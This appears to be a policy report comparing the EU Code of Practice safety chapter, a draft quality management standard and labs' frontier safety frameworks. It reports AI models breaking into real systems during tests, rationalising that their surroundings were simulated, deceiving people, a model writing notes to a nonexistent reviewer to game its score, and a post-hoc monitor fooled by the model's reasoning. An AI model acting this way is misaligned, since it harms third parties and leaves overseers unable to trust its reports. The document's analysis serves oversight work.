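Anthropic's response to a series of incidents in 2026 shows how corrective action works for a model. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic runs these tests before release, so clause 9.4 of the draft, which covers systems on the market, would not have applied. The Code, however, covers the whole life of a model, including its development.

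#### Containment and extent

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

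If the Code's five-day deadline applied, the first report to the AI Office was due on 29 July. Anthropic does not mention a report to any authority in its account, though it may have made one.

The next step under clause 9.6.1 is to find out how far the problem extends. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some records, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic reported in its September assessment of the incidents that it then searched about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

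#### The cause in the test set-up

The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the test environment. Anthropic had also relied too much on that environment being configured correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes it made. Outside testers must now confirm before every test that the environment is sealed. They must also check that the task is possible, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another. Prompts must include an instruction not to use the internet, which replaces the incorrect statement that the model had no access. A monitor ends the test if the model goes outside the permitted area.

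This part of the work is much like the pump maker's investigation of its calibration dates. Anthropic found a fault in a procedure, changed the procedure and can check whether people follow it.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. If it had stopped investigating then, it would have missed part of the cause. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and by pursuing their task recklessly.

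A separate incident supports the later conclusion. In 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection was not the cause.

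#### The cause in the model

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer tasks, some with faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so the training did not seem to reward it consistently.

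The investigation did find a decision that had probably made things worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these out for the second, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now says leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

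This was a planned change, and Anthropic reviewed it before release. Reviewers following a formal change control procedure might well have approved it too, because the test results differed so little. The tests did not include the situation in which the model later failed, a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

Anthropic then tested whether exercises of this kind have an effect. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued the training with a broader set of exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained with the broader set about 2.8. Because both later versions started from the same point, this is fairly good evidence that the exercises reduce the behaviour.

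#### Proof that the fix worked

Clause 9.6.1 requires a provider to review whether its corrective action worked. Anthropic simulated the incidents and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it is weak evidence that the corrective action worked. Opus 4.7, an older model, scored 22% on the same test and had still attacked a real company in one of the incidents, so a score of around 30% does not rule out the failure Anthropic was trying to prevent. Anthropic also had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before its investigation, and it regards the decline in newer models as a side effect of other changes to their training.

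The newer models behaved harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results mean for real situations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows it is in a simulation. In the paper's experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

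According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether the newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware that someone is testing them. More outside testing could help settle this, but Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

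The evidence for the new monitors is stronger, because Anthropic could run them on records of the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. An existing monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Clause 9.3.3 would require a provider to close this gap in its monitoring.

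### Does retraining remove a cause?

Corrective action has to remove the cause of a problem, but a developer that retrains a model to correct an unwanted behaviour often cannot say what caused it. The developer can show that the behaviour has become less common in its tests, but the training might have removed the cause, or the model might have learned to avoid the behaviour in situations like those tested.

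Retraining that makes a harmful behaviour rare benefits users even if the developer cannot explain the behaviour, so one could object that this standard is too high. Doctors use treatments whose mechanism they do not understand, and the draft does not say that a provider must fully understand a cause before acting on it. But the draft also requires action to prevent recurrence, and without an explanation the developer has little basis for predicting what the model will do in a situation it has not tested.

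A developer can more credibly say that retraining removed the cause of a behaviour if it identified what in the training encouraged the behaviour and took it out. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, apparently to earn a better score. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model had learned this, and changed the exercises responsible. To confirm the cause, a developer can train two copies from the same starting point, one with the suspected exercises and one without, and compare them on scenarios not used in training. Anthropic later ran an experiment close to this with Mythos 5.

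If the developer only trains the model on examples of the failure, it would be safer to record the result as reduced risk and the cause as unresolved. The pump maker could close its file once it had confirmed that the new software rejected uncalibrated scales, but the model developer would have to keep its containment measures in place and repeat the test on each new model, because later training could bring the behaviour back.

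## How does the Code of Practice's safety chapter compare with a quality management system?

The Code's safety chapter is the nearest equivalent to Article 17 for developers of the most capable models. Like the pump maker's quality management system, it requires written procedures, named responsibilities, checks before release and reviews afterwards. The main difference is that a quality management system covers every requirement a product has to meet, while the chapter covers only systemic risks. On those risks, the chapter is mostly stricter than CEN-CENELEC's draft.

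### One cycle in ten commitments

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides a developer's duties into ten commitments. The first seven form a cycle, and the other three, on responsibilities, incident reporting and records, support it. A developer whose next model may be good at breaking into computers would go through the cycle roughly as follows.

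The safety chapter starts with a safety framework (Commitment 1), which sets out how the developer will assess and reduce systemic risks. For cyberattacks, the developer might define three tiers of ability. A tier 1 model can exploit known flaws in badly protected computers, a tier 2 model can break into an ordinary company's network without human help, and a tier 3 model can do the same to a power grid. The framework describes the safeguards each tier would need. It also sets out when the developer will run quick tests during training, for example each time the total computing used doubles.

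The developer then identifies the systemic risks of its model (Commitment 2). Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The developer must also consider a longer list, including major accidents, privacy, public mental health and concentration of power, and decide which are systemic risks for its model. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to shut down the computers of several hospitals.

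In the analysis (Commitment 3), the developer combines tests of the model with other evidence, such as past incidents, expert interviews and the abilities of rival models. It works out how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact.

Suppose the tests show that the model has reached tier 2. The developer has to decide whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4). If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards (Commitments 5 and 6), perhaps by offering the model only to vetted security firms and better protecting its weights against theft. It then repeats the assessment, starting with identifying the risks. Once the developer finds the risks acceptable, it explains why in a Model Report to the AI Office (Commitment 7) and can release the model. Monitoring, incidents or a material change can lead the developer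 to repeat the process, and it reviews the framework at least once a year.

A developer has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. For example, it doesn't need outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. US regulators clear many medical devices similarly, by comparing them with a device already on the market. The exemption spares developers a lot of work on minor models, but it relies on quick benchmarks, and a low score can also mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full capabilities.

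### The chapter and the draft standard side by side

| Subject | The Code's safety chapter | CEN-CENELEC's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Separate roles for owning risks, monitoring them and providing assurance, with oversight at board level (Measure 8.1) | Named roles, including one that answers for approving risk controls (clause 5.3) |
| Accepting a risk | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification (4.1) | A risk management system that meets the law, with limits that the provider sets (8.1) |
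| Stopping | No further development, release or use unless the risks are acceptable (4.2) | No release until validation is complete (8.4) |
| Reporting on the product | A Model Report that goes to the AI Office, with regular updates (7.1 to 7.7) | Technical documentation that authorities can request (8.7) |
| Review | At least every 12 months after release (1.3) | At intervals that the provider plans (10.2) |
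| Records | Detailed descriptions, kept for 10 years; other evidence can stay where it is (10.1) | Approved, version-controlled documents, kept for at least the system's lifetime (4.5) |

#### Responsibility

Measure 8.1 separates the people whose work creates a risk from those who check it. An executive, such as the head of research, is responsible for managing the risks from the models their department builds. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also be in charge of research or products. Internal auditors, or others in a similar position, give assurance to a board committee, which oversees the developer's risk management. Banks manage risk in much the same way. A developer may organise itself differently, as long as it allocates the same four responsibilities.

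The draft requires a specific role for approving risk controls, but the person in that role does not have to be independent of product development. The head of product could therefore approve the controls on a product that is already late. The draft also does not require a channel for staff to raise concerns; it is optional. The Code requires developers to promote a healthy risk culture, and one sign of this is that they do not punish employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

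#### Accepting a risk

The tiers in Measure 4.1 must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The safety margin must allow for weak tests, safeguards that people get around, and improvements in the model after the assessment. Suppose tier 2 starts at a score of 60 on a hacking test, and the developer's earlier models gained up to 8 points after release as users found better tools. A margin of 8 points would mean treating any new model that scores 52 or more as having reached tier 2.

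Neither text specifies how much risk is too much. The Code's advantage is that the developer must justify its limits in a framework that the AI Office receives in full. A developer could still set the tier 2 threshold too high to suit itself, and AI Office staff would have to notice the problem.

#### Stopping

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must deal with them before going further.

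The draft also requires validation to be complete before release, but it sets no comparable condition for development. That is reasonable for a pump that is still being developed, but a frontier model can do harm before release, as Claude models did when they broke into real systems during tests.

The weakness of Measure 4.2 is that the developer decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It may submit the Model Report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.

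#### Reporting on the product

Technical documentation describes a system in enough detail to demonstrate compliance, and the provider gives it to an authority that makes a reasoned request. The developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office without being asked. In it, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its filters stop nearly all attempts at misuse, but that this would change if someone published a reliable way around them. If that happened, the developer would have to update the report.

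The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the AI Office asks. An official could use these to see whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because its tools crashed. But if a fault affected one run in ten, five random samples would include an affected run only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5).

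For its most capable models, the developer must send an updated Model Report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it is about to release a more capable model. The draft sets no schedule and requires documentation updates only when the system changes. But it also requires instructions for use, which the Model Report does not replace. The Lyon firm would normally see only a summary of the report, if the developer publishes one.

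#### Review

The yearly assessment in Measure 1.3 covers both whether the framework is adequate for the developer's models, including those it expects to have over the next 12 months, and whether the developer has followed it. The pump maker's audit checked only adherence. The developer must record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, and plan remedies if more are likely.

Clause 10.2 of the draft also covers both adequacy and adherence, but the provider chooses how often to review them and doesn't have to predict what it will be making in a year. A frontier developer needs such a prediction more than a pump maker does. The draft does require an extra review if the investigation of a serious incident finds the quality management system inadequate.

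Developers must send each new version of their framework to the AI Office within five business days. Measure 1.4 does not mention the assessment itself, so a company's list of its own lapses may stay inside the company unless the AI Office asks for it.

#### Records

The draft standard has stricter record-keeping requirements than the Code. The Code's Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, integration into systems, evaluations and safeguards. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions about risk, but it can leave that evidence where it is and compile it only if the AI Office asks.

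Under clause 4.5, the provider must have each document approved before anyone uses it, control its versions, and protect it from improper changes. An auditor could then establish years later which test plan was in force on the day of a release. A developer that followed only the Code might have to search for that plan in old chat messages. Frontier developers could adopt this part of quality management fairly easily, because it does not depend on what the model is for.

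### What only the Code covers

A manufacturer can survive the theft of a pump, but someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. The Code therefore treats the weights as something to guard, and Commitment 6 requires a security goal that covers dishonest insiders and outside criminals. Samwald and colleagues have in mind a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Developers must plan for an attack by an intelligence agency, which could spend far more, only if they expect one.

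The chapter's security measures include encryption, a register of every device that stores the model's weights, background checks on people who could gain access to them, and isolation that prevents a model from copying itself out. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. CEN-CENELEC's draft lists cybersecurity among the requirements for an AI system but leaves the detail to another standard.

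The draft also omits forecasts of future capability, which are useful because some safeguards take a long time to build. If a developer expects to reach tier 2 in nine months but needs a year to build the necessary security, it can spot the problem from the forecast while there is still time to delay training.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff. Unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies, a developer can go without them only if it has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The developer chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice in the Model Report, but they may not depend on it financially or in their management. The draft allows a provider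 to buy in testing services but does not require it.

### What only the standard covers

Clause 9.2 of the draft requires criteria for choosing suppliers and regular checks on their performance. It covers companies that label data or run tests as well as those that supply components. A supplier procedure that required proof that the test environment was isolated before the first test might have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, because an outside company had built that environment. The Code sets conditions for outside evaluators and for contractors who could reach the weights, but has no general procedure for suppliers.

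The draft requires procedures for handling data, from acquisition and labelling to storage and destruction. The safety chapter deals with training data only where it affects systemic risk. For example, it lists removing harmful material as a possible safeguard. A developer could follow the chapter without checking whether the people who rate its model's answers understand their instructions, even though those ratings affect how the model responds to every user.

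The draft's competence rules cover everyone whose work affects quality, and the provider must keep evidence that they are competent. The Code describes suitable qualifications for the teams that evaluate models, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, but not for the engineer who approves a new system prompt.

The draft defines a complaint as a claim that an AI system breaks the rules or has caused harm. Providers must gather complaints where applicable, and their reviews should consider how they handled those complaints. The Code suggests channels for feedback but does not guarantee that anyone will investigate a user's complaint if it falls short of a serious incident.

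#### Inaccuracy and discrimination

The Code treats everyday faults mainly as possible causes of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues list discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the model tendencies that can lead to it. Developers must also consider non-discrimination when listing possible risks. To count as systemic, however, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

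Suppose 5,000 employers use recruitment tools that run on the same updated model as the Lyon firm's. The effect on women's chances of being hired could be large and widespread. But older and weaker models also rank CVs unfairly, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the chapter would not require the developer to measure the gap.

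There is a reasonable case for limiting the chapter to systemic risk. Article 55 of the Act covers only systemic risk, and safety staff who had to follow up every translation error would have less time to work on risks such as biological weapons. Downstream providers can also test their own products if they are told about changes to the model, though the rules do not ensure that they will be.

### Legal effect

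Unlike EN 18286, the Code gives no presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues write in their list of objectives that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

A presumption of conformity would be hard to attach to the chapter as it stands, because many of its measures require whatever is "appropriate", which can mean following best practice or going beyond it. The glossary defines best practice as what developers of these models agree works best. This lets the requirements keep up with a fast-moving field, but it also gives the regulated companies a lot of influence over them. The recitals limit that influence by adding that developers will often need at least the state of the art, which the chapter defines as ahead of best practice.

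According to the chapter's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover the same matters. A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 might, for example, use its existing reviews and records as part of its evidence.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's official web page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter would not apply to them. xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta has not signed, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them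 apply the Code consistently.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information, evaluate models and order corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned their models' break-ins. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Some of the questions came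 from the panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

The AI Office has also opened a confidential reporting channel for downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). The Lyon firm could use it if the developer of its model failed to supply the information that Article 53 requires. Whistleblowers have a separate tool.

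#### Do the rules cover tests before release?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the break-ins raise questions about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times article according to which it is unclear whether the Act covers OpenAI's incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

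Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The two could be reconciled if a developer has no duties for a model it never releases but must account for the whole history of one it does. On a stricter reading of the exemption, the Code's duties before release would be promises that the AI Office could not enforce with a fine. These duties are among the chapter's main advantages over the draft standard, and the stricter reading would weaken them.

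### Criticism of the Code

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

Meta's objection has some basis. For example, Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and a recital to the Act refers to independent external testing only "as appropriate", whereas the Code normally requires it. However, the article is so general that any code had to add detail, and a developer can refuse the Code and comply in another way. But Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters by other means, so officials may still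 judge developers that refuse the Code against it.

The concern about trade secrets is weaker because the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, and developers may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish.

Civil society groups mostly worry that the rules are too easy to satisfy on paper. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

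The Code provides some means of checking, such as the random samples and the outside evaluators, and the AI Office can now test models itself, but this work takes skilled people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should focus its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models.

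Politicians have criticised the pace of enforcement. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The EU might have found out the same way even if officials had been more active, because the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and does not stop them from publishing first.

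A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. After four months, the AI Office appears to have sent requests for information but imposed no fines.

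## What do developers' own safety frameworks add, and what do they lack?

The best-known developers had safety frameworks before the Code's safety chapter required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required these documents at the time, so each company chose what to promise.

The frameworks work much like the risk tiers in the Code. A developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further.

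For example, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes this threshold in its comparison of twelve published frameworks. A developer might test for this by asking two groups of science graduates to plan the same laboratory work, one with the model and one without. If the group with the model did much better, the developer would have to add filters and protect the model's weights before release.

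Tests of this kind reverse the usual incentive to investigate a low score. A company that sells fracture detectors wants its software to score above 95%, so its engineers look hard for anything that holds the score down. A developer that tests its model for weapons knowledge can release it sooner, and with fewer safeguards, if the score is low, so it has no commercial reason to find out why the model did badly.

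### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each area. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk before release. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, so it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

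OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

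On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned outside tests with government agencies and safety organisations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

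OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released it two days later (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Only a limited group of testers could use its full cybersecurity abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

The framework had an effect here, because a test result stopped some work and restricted who could use the model. But OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued that the 2025 version is not much of a commitment because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A reviewer cannot check "sufficiently minimise" the way a technician can check the pump maker's requirement of "within 5%".

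### Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0, a model reached the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helped people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

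This is close to how safety engineers define risk, because expected harm combines probability and severity. But the definition is hard to apply. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Expected deaths then rise from one to three a year. One assessor could say that two extra expected deaths a year are not severe, while another could say that any increase in the chance of such an attack is severe. Assessors also can't determine the probabilities by experiment, so they have to estimate them from scenarios and expert judgement.

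Google DeepMind starts with tests meant to give early warning. Its wider assessment builds on them and ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk has become significant but not yet critical. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

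An earlier trigger is useful because abilities develop gradually. With only one threshold, a small test error could determine whether a model gets all of the safeguards or none.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Faster research could bring models to all the other thresholds before anyone has the safeguards ready.

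Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI capabilities could improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without such help. In the second case, automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

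Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

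When a result is this close to the limit, a safety margin like the one in the Code is needed. Anthropic's first policy had one, a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the dangerous level. The company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide a buffer should be. The current threshold has no numerical margin, but Anthropic can also treat a model as having reached it based on what the company expects, without waiting for a measurement.

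On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, but Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge the decision.

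Under the policy, Anthropic intends at this threshold to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to carry out ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and produce reports that at least one disinterested outside expert will review.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to delay its models only in particular situations, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks best,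 so this looks more like a management decision than an automatic result of the threshold.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's written policy was stricter until February 2026. It committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe.

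OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

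The argument about competitors is reasonable with respect to total risk, but every developer can make it about the others. A pump maker cannot defend an inaccurate pump by pointing to a worse one. Because the law holds competitors to the same accuracy limit, the pump maker also loses less by complying. Voluntary frameworks have no such common minimum.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, gives the revised policy a mixed verdict. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but it also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

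### Too dangerous to release, or not good enough?

Developers use a safety framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release with the safeguards they have. A quality management system is for checking that a product consistently meets its requirements, and a model can pass either check and fail the other.

The update that cut the Lyon firm's recommendation rate for women from 29% to 24% would fall far below all three thresholds above. Most of the frameworks in METR's comparison do not mention discrimination. NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, but neither company supplies the firm's model.

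A quality management system has the opposite weakness, because it can miss any danger that no requirement covers. For example, if no requirement prohibited a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, an auditor might count a clear explanation as evidence that the model reliably follows users' instructions.

Safety frameworks and quality management also complement each other, because a decision to release a dangerous model depends on safeguards that must keep working after release. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests when the developer tests it. A month later, an engineer updates the filter to reduce false alarms, and it now blocks 99%. Ten times as many dangerous requests get through, although the model and its threshold are the same. Under change control, someone would have to test the new filter against the old limit before it went live.

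Anthropic's policy partly covers this. It promises either to keep safeguards in line with the company's latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes. But Anthropic publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months, so a reader would learn of the weaker filter long after people had begun to exploit it.

Anthropic's safety roadmap, a published list of goals, is closer to ordinary quality management. Clause 6 of CEN-CENELEC's draft requires verifiable quality objectives, and one of the roadmap's goals would probably qualify. Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good at getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters as all its bug bounty participants combined. It would judge the result with a report comparing the two sets of findings. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026.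 Unlike thresholds, such goals give a company something to improve in the periods when its models are not gaining a new dangerous ability.

### What the comparisons found

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. METR counted how many of these documents contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
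| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| How often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies had a process for changing their rules, but four had no conditions for halting development. The low figure for full abilities is also a concern because developers benefit from low scores. These counts cover what the companies wrote, and a company may test more or less carefully than it promised. They also go out of date. METR credited Anthropic with both kinds of halting condition based on version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced with more limited commitments.

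*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the content of the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise that work. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice in each area would have scored only 52%. Few companies had quantified how much risk they would tolerate or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

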